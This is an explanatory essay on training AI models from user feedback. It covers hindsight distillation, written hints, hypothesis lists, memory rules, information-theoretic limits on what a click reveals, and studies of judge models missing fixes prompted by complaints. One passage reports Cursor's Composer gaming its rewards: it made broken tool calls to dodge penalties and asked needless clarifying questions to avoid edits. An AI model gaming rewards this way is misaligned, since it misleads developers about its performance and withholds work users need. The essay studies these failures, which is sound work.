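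The real method instead gives words such as "Hey" and "Just" strongly negative advantages when a user asks for an email to be more formal. This is because the prompt tells the model to use the follow-up as guidance for a better answer, not to guess which answer came before. The method therefore depends on how well the model follows that instruction, and the proposition gives no reason to think it will follow it well.

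The ratio measures how much a message changes the model's own predictions. It is a good guide to what the user wanted if the model has understood the message, but it can be just as large if the model has misunderstood. If the Python user replies, "what does the loop do?", this could be a complaint that the answer explained too little, or curiosity from someone who was glad the answer was short. If the model takes it for a complaint, training makes it less likely to end an answer after the code, and later answers grow longer. Nothing in the loss compares the model's interpretation with what the user meant. The lesson is also a row of numbers rather than a written statement, so a developer can't read it and disagree.

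Messages unrelated to the answer seem to do little harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted heatmaps of the advantages for 24 exchanges. In one, the user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 × 4 is, and the advantages are close to zero throughout. Their run on random conversations, where feedback was rarer, also suggests that irrelevant messages do little harm. But the heatmaps are only illustrations, and an obvious change of subject is an easy case. They do not test the harder case of a message that is about the answer but easy to misread. The team also noticed that a change of subject sometimes produced slightly positive advantages. In those cases, training would treat a user who gave up on the email and moved on as slightly satisfied.

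Tests with known preferences come closer to measuring fidelity. The team had Qwen3-8B play a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners, and trained Qwen3-4B on the simulated user's replies. After 50 exchanges the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in over 95%. When the simulated user's tastes reversed, the model adapted to them. This shows that the method can learn a preference that the replies express. But the same Qwen3-8B also judged the results, and a simulated user who keeps reacting to one fixed taste is much easier to understand than a person.

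### Putting the hint into words

Other systems have a model write down what the follow-up meant before the comparison with hindsight. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant this way while people use it. After each reply from the user, a judge model votes several times on whether the previous answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the score. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a real correction. If it does, the judge writes a short hint, and the assistant is trained to match the probabilities it produces itself when the hint is in its prompt.

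A reply without a correction, such as the paper's example "thanks, looks good", produces a score but no hint. The same rule would suit the thumbs-up on the Python answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues use this rule because forced hints are poor and make training unstable.

The system's way of choosing between hints is less reassuring. The judge may write several, and the system keeps the one that changes the assistant's most likely tokens least. This makes training faster. With a 32-billion-parameter model, simulated users got what they wanted after about 12.5 sessions, compared with 16.1 when the system picked hints at random. But the rule favours the interpretation closest to what the assistant already tends to say. If a user means something unusual, the system may pass over the hint that captures it and choose a blander one.

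Some evidence suggests that models learn better from a written note about later events than from the raw record of them. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt at a task could make the student worse than before training, because the teacher rewarded copying that attempt. Condensing the later events into feedback on a single turn avoided this. The experiments tested agents on tasks, where success is easier to define than a user's satisfaction.

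In *MIMESIS* (2026), a model also plays the user. This simulated user reacts to an agent, the reaction becomes a coaching note, and training moves the agent towards what it would have done if it had seen the note. *MIMESIS* states that a model generates these reactions and that they don't record what any person was thinking. The same caution would suit notes about real users, because a model still writes those notes.

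### Keeping several guesses about a user

A hint concerns one reply, but people's preferences show up across many conversations and are often unclear in any one of them. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) has a model keep a list of guesses about each user, each written as a sentence with a confidence score from 1 to 5. After the thumbs-up on the Python answer, the list might hold three possible explanations instead of a single lesson: "prefers short answers with code" at 2, "likes encouragement" at 1, and "gives a thumbs-up to end a conversation politely" at 1.

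The HypReflect system divides a user's history into chunks and writes a separate set of guesses for each. It then reviews several sets together, merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and dropping guesses that no longer have support. Each review covers a limited window to keep the work manageable. With a window of four, the review after the tenth chunk would cover the merged list from after the seventh and the new sets from the eighth, ninth and tenth. Training again uses the hindsight comparison, in which student and teacher both receive the current list but only the teacher receives the user's next message.

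Hwang and colleagues tested three small models on three tasks: adapting to a simulated user's feedback on style, using facts users had mentioned in earlier sessions, and using somebody's past choices to predict which flight they would choose. HypReflect did better than plain hindsight training in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, usually by half a point to four points. A version that also kept a summary of the conversations did better in all nine. Revising a single running summary after each chunk did worse than using the raw history in six of the nine. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to early errors carrying forward and recent remarks overwriting older, valid ones.

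The flight task is the most useful of the three because it has right answers. Giving an untrained model the list of guesses improved its accuracy by 4.6 points on average, so the guesses contain information about users. Hindsight training on the raw history improved accuracy far more, from about 41% to 62–74% depending on the model, and HypReflect added at most 1.6 points to that. Being able to read and correct the guesses is therefore a stronger reason to write them down than the gain in accuracy.

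The system relies on the model's judgement at many points. The model decides whether "make it shorter" was about one email or reflected the person's general preference, and which of two conflicting guesses to keep. It also assigns the confidence scores, so a score of 4 is the model's rating of its own guess, not a frequency calculated from the user's behaviour.

### Training on the comment itself

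The systems above all convert a comment into something else, even if only a set of token scores. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps the comment as written, puts it before the question, and trains a model to produce the answer the comment was about. From an answer with the comment "correct but far too long", the model learns what a correct but overlong answer looks like. When someone later uses the model, the developer puts a favourable comment before the question, and the model writes the kind of answer that would receive that comment.

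With *c* for the comment, the trained model approximates

π(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*),

where π_ref is the original model and the last term is the chance that answer *y* would draw comment *c*. This is the Bayesian rule that gave the wrong result for complaints in hindsight training. Here it gives the right one, because the developer conditions on praise, and the answers most likely to have drawn praise are the ones to reproduce.

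In the first stage of training, a 7-billion-parameter model answers mathematics problems, a second model comments on one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and the first model learns from both. In the second stage, the first model answers new problems, each preceded by a favourable comment, and learns from fresh comments on its answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning on numerical scores from the same source reached 38.4%.

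The model clearly uses the comments. On one benchmark, it solved 68.5% of problems after a favourable comment and 17.1% after one calling the answer incoherent. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% after the favourable comment.

This design leaves the least room for interpretation during training, but Luo and colleagues used only comments written by GPT-5-nano, some in the style of a professional reviewer and some in the style of a casual user. The casual comments improved the model, but by 2.5 points less than the professional ones. It is still unknown whether comments from real users would also improve it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that a model trained on critiques in full may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

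The experiment also had trouble with the kind of lesson the Python click produced. When the favourable comments praised conciseness, answers got shorter each round and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues think that short answers drew approving comments, which made the next answers even shorter, and they solved the problem by removing comments about length. A thumbs-up would give this method almost nothing to condition on, so the model would learn to write whatever tends to get a thumbs-up, including goodbyes.

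### Lessons that stay in memory

A system can also use a lesson without training the assistant, by storing it as text and adding it to the prompt when it seems relevant. This takes less computation than training, and a person can read the lesson and delete it. But every stored lesson takes up space in the prompt, and lessons can go wrong in storage. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared their training method with two memory tools, Mem0 and Cognee. When each simulated user had a separate model, all three methods needed about 15 sessions to satisfy the user. Training needed fewer sessions, about 10, only when three users shared one model.

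The clearest account of such a system in commercial use comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its Bugbot reviews pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase, and has written its own rules since April 2026. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* lists three sources for these rules: downvotes on Bugbot's comments, replies to them, and human reviewers' comments about problems Bugbot missed. Bugbot turns these into candidate rules and tests them against new pull requests. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* confirms that Bugbot automatically promotes rules that gather support and disables those that stop being useful. Users can edit or delete any rule.

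By the time of Zhao's post, users had turned the feature on in more than 110,000 code repositories, and Bugbot had written more than 44,000 rules. That is fewer than one rule for every two repositories, so the threshold for writing a rule does not seem very low. Waiting for further evidence also guards against reading too much into one downvote. Zhao does not say how much evidence a rule needs, or how many rules are based on unexplained downvotes. Zhao also reports that developers now resolve nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot flags, up from 52% in July 2025, but attributes the improvement to earlier offline experiments rather than to the rules.

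In May 2026, Anthropic introduced dreaming, a feature for developers who build agents on its platform. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and curates an agent's memory. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* adds that it reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory while leaving the old one intact. A developer can therefore compare the two. Dreaming draws on everything in a session, not only users' reactions, so a pattern in the new memory may come from a user's complaint, a failed command or the model's own habits. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the purpose as identifying memories worth storing for future tasks, which leaves that judgment to the model.

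### What companies disclose about training

Cursor is also unusually open about training a model's weights on user reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

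Whether an edit survives is a good signal because it records what a programmer did and needs little interpretation. A dissatisfied follow-up needs much more interpretation, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor recognises one. They do describe two problems with the rewards. At first, the pipeline discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Each of those questions would look like ordinary caution in a log, but Cursor found the problem by noticing that the rate of edits was falling.

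Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks hard to sustain, and that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. The second claim is true by definition, as they say, but the whole difficulty is getting a reward that does capture what users want.

Other companies disclose much less. OpenAI tells users that it may train on their conversations unless they opt out, and that if someone who has opted out still gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation is tied to that feedback. A model interpreting the click could use that conversation as context, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it has a model write out what the click meant. None of these companies describes using a model to turn bare clicks into written reasons and then training weights on them. They may be doing this anyway, since they publish few details of how they train,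 and the research systems show that it would be easy to build.

| Design | Reaction used | What the model writes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Comments in follow-up messages | A category and a quotation | Weights, trained on praised answers |
| Rewriting (Shi and colleagues) | Signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | A preference summary and a new answer | Weights, trained on preference pairs |
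| Rewriting with personas (Jin and colleagues) | Follow-ups and the user's whole history | A persona and a revised answer | Weights, trained on preference pairs |
| Hindsight distillation (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | The next message, whatever it contains | Nothing; it rescores its old answer | Weights, token by token |
| Written hints (*OpenClaw-RL*) | Replies and results from tools | A score, and a hint if there is a correction | Weights, while in use |
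| Hypotheses (Hwang and colleagues) | Feedback, stated facts and choices | Guesses with confidence scores | The stored list and the weights |
| Conditioning on comments (Luo and colleagues) | Comments, all simulated so far | Nothing, apart from the simulated comments | Weights, trained on answers with their comments |
| Bugbot rules (Cursor) | Downvotes, replies and reviewers' comments | Rules for later reviews | Stored instructions only |
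| Dreaming (Anthropic) | Whole sessions, including any reactions | A reorganised memory | Stored memory only |
| Composer (Cursor) | Surviving edits, follow-ups and other responses | Not disclosed; the output is a reward | Weights, as often as every five hours |

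## How much of a lesson can come from the user?

When an interpreter reads the thumbs-up on the Python answer, the click is its only input that depends on how the user reacted. A click carries little information, so the reaction can add only a little to the lesson.

### An upper limit

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what someone gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a predictable answer is worth less. The entropy of a reaction *R* is the average number of bits gained by learning which reaction occurred:

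*H*(*R*) = −Σ *p*(*r*) log₂ *p*(*r*).

Suppose 2% of answers get a thumbs-up, 1% get a thumbs-down and 97% get nothing. The three terms in the entropy sum are 0.113, 0.066 and 0.043, so the reaction carries at most about 0.22 bits per answer on average. Those rates are high. In the Google logs, 0.6% of turns drew a thumb, which lowers the maximum to below 0.06 bits. For hearts on Meta AI, it is about 0.01 bits.

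Interpretation cannot raise this limit. Let *W* be what the user wanted, *C* the conversation and *L* the lesson, and let *I*(*W*; *L* | *C*) be the information the lesson carries about the user's wishes beyond what the conversation already gives. Then

*I*(*W*; *L* | *C*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *R* | *C*) ≤ *H*(*R* | *C*) ≤ *H*(*R*).

The first step is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that no computation on a signal can add information about the signal's source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to model-made training data in general, and their short proof carries over. The information that the reaction and the lesson jointly carry about *W* can be split in two ways:

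*I*(*W*; *R* | *C*) + *I*(*W*; *L* | *R*, *C*) = *I*(*W*; *L* | *C*) + *I*(*W*; *R* | *L*, *C*).

The interpreter saw only the conversation and the reaction, so the lesson adds no information about this user for anyone who has both. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the lesson contains no more information about the user than the reaction did, even if the lesson is a five-hundred-word profile written from one click.

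The rest of the chain holds because no signal can carry more information than its entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards, uses the same reasoning to bound the information developers add when they train several versions of a model and keep one. Choosing among eight versions adds at most three bits. The paper also warns that a few bits can have a large effect, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. A thumbs-down carries little information, but it would matter a great deal if it stopped a developer from releasing a harmful model.

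The 0.22 bits per answer is also an average, and most answers get no feedback. A thumbs-up is rare, so it can carry up to 5.6 bits, while silence can carry no more than 0.04. A million answers could yield as much as 220,000 bits in total, which is plenty for learning what users want in general, provided the feedback reflects what they want.

The limit also doesn't apply to everything true in a lesson. Without the click, the interpreter could still correctly write that this person likes short answers, based on "keep it short" in the first message or on the fact that most programmers like short answers.

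A written complaint can carry much more information. *LLMZip* (2023) quotes an older estimate by Cover and King that English carries at most about 1.3 bits per character, so a 200-character complaint could carry about 260 bits, more than forty times the maximum for a thumbs-up. The true figure is probably lower, because *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds structure over long stretches of text that makes later characters easier to predict. Much of the remaining information concerns spelling and phrasing rather than the user's wishes, but a complaint, unlike a click, can include a reason.

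### The Python click in numbers

The limit is the most information a click could carry. To work out how much a click actually carries about the user's reason, an interpreter needs to apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each reason by the chance of a click if that reason is the true one, then rescaling the products so they add up to one.

Suppose the interpreter considers four kinds of user. One values brevity, one values the code, one likes being praised, and one has no opinion of the answer but occasionally clicks to be polite. The first three each have a 6% chance of clicking on this answer, and the polite one has a 2% chance. These numbers are invented for illustration.

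| Reason | Prior | Chance of a click | Product | After the click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.54 |
| Code | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.32 |
| Praise | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| Courtesy | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.056, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Courtesy is now less likely, and the other three are each 7% more likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the last column and the prior is about 0.04 bits. If the user told the developer the reason, the probabilities would shift by about 1.7 bits on average.

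The click left brevity, code and praise in the same 5:3:1 ratio as before, so their ranking comes entirely from the interpreter. An interpreter that started with praise at 0.5 and brevity at 0.1 would finish with praise at 0.54 and brevity at 0.11. It would then write that users enjoy encouragement, despite having read the same click and applied the same rule correctly.

The upper limit is also very loose in this example. The entropy of the reaction is 0.31 bits, but averaged over clicks and silences, the reaction carries only about 0.0025 bits of information about the reason. Nearly all of the rest is chance, because even a user who loves the answer usually doesn't click.

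A few words from the user would provide more information than the click. Suppose the user had typed "thanks, nice and short", and people who value brevity are ten times as likely to write that as anyone else. The probability that the user values brevity would then rise from 0.50 to 0.91, a change of 0.56 bits, which is about thirteen times the change from the click.

More clicks of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. If the user clicked on ten more answers that were all short, all contained code and all opened with a compliment, the probability of courtesy would drop almost to zero. The probabilities of the other three explanations would approach 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, the same 5:3:1 ratio as before, and would stay there even after a thousand such clicks.

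Economists often face this problem, because several accounts of an economy can fit the same statistics equally well. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide the prior into a part that data can revise and a part they call unrevisable. In the Python case, clicks can revise the probability that the user cares about the answer at all, but not how that probability is shared among brevity, code and praise, because all three predict the same clicks. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that policy decisions based on such an analysis still depend on the unrevisable part, however much data arrives.

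A prior that the data cannot revise can make a result look much better supported than it is. Giacomini and Kitagawa examined a standard model of monetary policy and found that some common assumptions about the direction of the policy's effects did little to narrow the possible answers, so conventional estimates mostly reflected the choice of prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes similar findings in other applications, but in its own analysis of the oil market, the unrevisable prior had little influence on the estimated effects of a supply shock. Researchers can therefore measure a prior's influence case by case, and it is sometimes small.

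### Why a choice does not show its reason

The Python answer had three features that might have prompted the click. Real answers differ in many more, including vocabulary, layout, confidence, accuracy and order of presentation. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this as a basic difficulty in learning preferences from choices. Two options may differ in thousands of ways, and the choice does not show which difference mattered.

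They treat it as part of a broader difficulty that *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) identified in systems that learn from behaviour. Developers of these systems usually care about a state of mind, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, but have data only on what people did. Inferring the state of mind requires a theory of how it produces the behaviour. Similarly, a submarine's crew can turn the return time of a sonar pulse into a distance only because physicists know how fast sound travels in water.

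Kleinberg et al. illustrate the problem with an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks to match. The owner cannot resist Doritos and had been coping by buying only small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat more, so it orders more and larger bags. The owner ends up eating more than they want to, and better predictions of eating would only make this worse.

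They also describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. For users in the United States, the news feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for how much the content interested the user. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers did not find the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. They attributed the difference to quick, automatic clicking in the feed. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure increased the bias.

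A thumbs-up is also a quick action. The compliment at the top of the Python answer might have put the user in a good mood and made a click more likely, even if the user didn't want compliments or notice the effect. So the interpreter has to infer both which feature caused the click and whether the user would, on reflection, consider it a good reason for a thumbs-up.

No method can infer what a person wants from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants.

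Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The simplest explanations of any behaviour include that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed routine, that they always do exactly what they want, and that they always do the opposite of what they want. All three fit the behaviour perfectly, and all three are simpler than the realistic explanation, which is that the person has an ordinary mixture of good sense and human weakness.

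Nothing in the log shows that the Python user didn't click thumbs-up out of hatred for the answer. Almost everyone would rule this out, but only by assuming something about how people behave. Likewise, "Just the code, please" is good evidence about what a user wants only because people usually mean what they type. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and conclude that any system for inferring preferences needs some of them.

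### What a good prior can do

An interpreter is not at fault for using a prior, because every inference about a person needs one. People make these inferences so easily that they seldom notice. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student choosing Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education. Nobody would guess that the student prefers names near the start of the alphabet, although the choice fits both explanations.

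Training directly on clicks also relies on priors. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, the usual preference model assumes that every difference between two answers is an equally plausible cause of the choice. This is a bad assumption about people. A model trained to predict hearts without any information about why people leave them can easily learn to value "bye", as Meta's did. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about why people like things, and would probably have recognised the goodbye as a coincidence. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that models asked to explain choices in words reliably gave sensible reasons, and that preference dimensions proposed by a model improved predictions of people's choices.

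Web search shows how useful a sound assumption can be. People click more on results near the top of the page, partly because they read downwards and stop when they find something good enough. A search engine that treated every click as a vote for quality would keep promoting whatever it had already put first. Researchers measured this effect with eye tracking, and search engines could then correct for it when learning from clicks. Kleinberg et al. use this example to argue that an inference can be worth making even if it is imperfect. But the assumption in this case came from observing people, not from a model's general impression of them.

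A developer could similarly improve an interpreter's prior by surveying users. Suppose the developer surveyed a few hundred people who had clicked on short answers with code, and found that 90% had clicked because of the code. An interpreter that wrote "the user wanted working code" after every such click would be right about nine times in ten, as long as later users resembled those in the survey. Each click would still add almost nothing to the lesson, but the assumption behind the lesson would have come from users, and the developer could say which users were surveyed and when.

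If the interpreter's prior is wrong, its mistakes will mostly point in the same direction, because it applies the same prior to every click. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but as Li and colleagues note, a consistent bias accumulates.

Recording only a single best guess makes this worse. Suppose 10,000 users click on answers like the Python one, and each time the interpreter records the most probable reason. The training data will then contain 10,000 lessons in favour of brevity. The interpreter's own estimate is that brevity was the reason in only 54% of cases, which would make about 4,600 of those lessons wrong. This happens in a single pass, before repeated training can strengthen the prior further.

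Laundering is a separate fault, and it can occur even when the prior is right. An honest record of the Python click would give a 96% probability that the user liked something about the answer, and would label the split among brevity, code and praise as the interpreter's assumption. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend this kind of separation for economic estimates, by reporting the lowest and highest probability a conclusion could have under any choice of the unrevisable prior. For "the user clicked because the answer was short", the range is 0 to 96%.

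A range that wide is not much use as a training label, but developers have to train on something. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* discusses decision rules for such cases, including one that picks the option with the smallest expected loss under the least favourable prior. A developer who reasoned this way would hesitate to shorten a thousand other answers because of these clicks, since that helps only if brevity was the reason for them. Keeping working code in answers to coding questions is safer, because it does little harm if the user clicked for some other reason.

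### Separating the reasons

The 5:3:1 ratio could not change because the three features always appeared together. Suppose the same user later gives a thumbs-up to a long answer with working code and no compliment. If a user has only a 2% chance of clicking when an answer lacks what they care about, this one click would raise the probability that the user cares about code from the original prior of 0.30 to 0.56, and lower the probability for brevity from 0.50 to 0.31. The change is about 0.21 bits, five times as much as before. After three such clicks, the probability for code would be 0.92.

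Few people click that often, so a developer would have to pool reactions from many users. The most reliable way to learn which features affect clicks is to vary them at random. The assistant could give some users a short answer and others a long one, include a compliment in half of each, and provide either a complete script or only the key lines. If short answers attract more clicks than long ones, length is the cause, because on average nothing else differs between the two groups. Existing logs are much less useful because short answers with code mostly go to people who asked short questions about code, and those people may click for reasons unrelated to the answer's features.

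A large service can collect enough answers for such an experiment. A developer needs about 3,800 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 2% to 3% by the usual statistical standard. If clicks are as rare as in the Google logs, detecting a rise from 0.6% to 0.9% takes about 13,000 answers in each group. As long as the effect of one feature doesn't depend heavily on the others, testing three features at once requires hardly any more answers than testing one, because every answer counts towards all three comparisons.

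A language model's knowledge of people would still be useful for listing which of the thousands of differences between answers are worth testing. Users' reactions would then determine which differences stay on the list. If the model is wrong about brevity, the experiment can expose the error, whereas an interpreter that explains clicks one at a time would repeat it. But if the model leaves the true reason for users' reactions off the list, the experiment may never find it.

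Pooling produces averages, which can hide disagreement. If short answers raise the click rate by one point among working programmers and lower it by one point among an equal number of students, the developer will see no overall effect of length. The developer could analyse the groups separately, which would take more data, but would first have to suspect that they differ.

Even a clean result shows only what causes clicks. If compliments raise the rate of thumbs-ups, the developer still doesn't know whether they make answers more useful. Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing quick reactions with more deliberate ones, and asking a small sample of people what they want. For the Python answer, a developer could check whether users went on to run the script and keep it. If a compliment increased thumbs-ups but not the share of users who ran and kept the script, it probably made the answer more pleasant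 but no more useful.

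## Do interpreters report users' wishes or their own?

Information theory limits how much an interpreter can learn from a user's reaction, and the interpreter may ignore even that. The most direct evidence comes from two research teams that compared answers a model wrote after reading a user's written complaint with answers it wrote without the complaint. One team concluded that complaints are too noisy to be reliable training data. The other concluded that they help a great deal, but that the models grading the answers often failed to detect the improvement.

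### A complaint that seemed not to help

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi took conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini find messages that complained about an answer, then write two new answers to the original request, one based on the request alone and one based also on the disappointing answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two.

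The outcome depended on whether the reward model was shown the user's complaint. On the LMSYS data, answers written with the complaint beat answers written afresh in 48% of comparisons when the reward model was shown the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. Against the answer that had disappointed the user, they won 89% and 61%. So the new answers did respond to the complaints, but the reward model didn't rate them above fresh answers even when it was shown the complaint.

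Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations for each version. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded both tests.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
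| LMSYS, written without the complaint | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, written with the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores, one of them by 20 points. Vicuna ended up worse on WildBench than before training. New answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well on WildBench as new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, so complaints were not a good guide to which requests to train on.

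Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. That is plausible, but the design allows two other explanations. First, the model that was given the complaint was also given the old answer, often from a much weaker model, and may have fixed parts of it instead of writing a better one. Second, GPT-4 graded the trained models on new questions without being shown what any user had complained about, so it could reward only the improvements it could detect without that information.

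### Answers broken on purpose

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether graders miss real improvements. To do this they needed answers with known faults. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests, mainly about software, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer, one for each kind of error:

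- swapping a cause and its effect
- deleting a crucial detail
- replacing a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one
- reversing a piece of logic, such as a condition in a program

In one example, a database command to delete inactive accounts lost its condition, so it would have deleted every account. For each faulty answer, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint explaining how to fix it.

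Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, both wrote two revisions of each faulty answer. The only difference was whether the model was shown the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether each revision had dealt with it. The team repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

| Model and data | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
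|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The complaint helped in every case, and it helped the small model most. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different rates for Qwen3-8B on inserted errors, 49.2% and 80.8%, but the gap is still more than 30 points.)

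Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. This is how developers often use a judge, a model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. For real complaints, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's uninformed revision 55% of the time and the informed one 33%, and the rest were ties. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 35%.

Those choices may not be mistakes, since both revisions may have fixed the problem and the uninformed one may have been better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked just at cases where only the informed revision had fixed the problem, so the judge should have chosen it every time.

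| Model and data | Cases where only the informed revision worked | Judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 205 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 574 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 215 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 274 | 54% |

The judge could detect the inserted errors when comparing an original answer with its faulty copy, choosing the original at least 96.6% of the time. But two revisions differ in many ways, and when the judge compared them, good presentation seems to have outweighed the error. Gemini 3 Flash made more changes to facts, logic and completeness when it was given a complaint, and more changes to tone and layout when it wasn't.

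The team took answers that Gemini 3 Flash had revised without fixing the problem the user complained about, and had it revise them again, either with the complaint or without it. This was meant to give the revisions made with the complaint some of the same polish as those made without it. The judge still preferred the answers revised twice without the complaint, by 57% to 29%. In 123 cases, only the version revised with the complaint fixed the problem, and the judge chose that version in 34% of them.

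### Judging what a model cannot fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models judge badly on the same problems they cannot solve without help. They tested this using the 574 pairs in which Qwen3-8B had fixed an inserted error only when given the complaint, so the correct choice was known. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs from this set, having also revised the same faulty answers itself. It judged 87.7% of pairs correctly when it had fixed the error without the complaint, compared with 72.2% when it had needed the complaint.

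This would be expected if recognising a correction requires the same knowledge as making it. Suppose the Python user's server runs an old version of Python, and the user writes "this crashes on my server". A revision with older, clumsier commands would solve the problem, but a judge that sees only the original request cannot know about the server and will probably prefer the modern version.

A stronger judge can partly make up for this. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions of inserted errors, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, another fairly small model, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the informed revision in 95.2% of the cases where only that one worked. Judges more often miss what a complaint contributed when they have similar knowledge gaps to the model they are judging. This is a problem for a company training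 its strongest model, because it has no stronger model to use as the judge. Even the strongest judge cannot know about the user's server unless someone mentions it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this failure may show how valuable feedback is. If judges cannot recognise what users contributed, that information is probably missing from the models' weights, and more training on model-written data would not supply it. They tested only revisions. They expect the same bias to affect training but have not shown that it does.

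### How solid the figures are

The results for inserted errors are fairly reliable. People checked 64 answers with inserted errors and found that 92.2% were wrong. They also mostly agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro about whether a revision had fixed the error (a kappa of 0.81). The team had also inserted errors into creative writing, but only 59.4% of the 32 samples checked were worse, presumably because changing a detail doesn't always make a story worse. The team left creative writing out of the main results.

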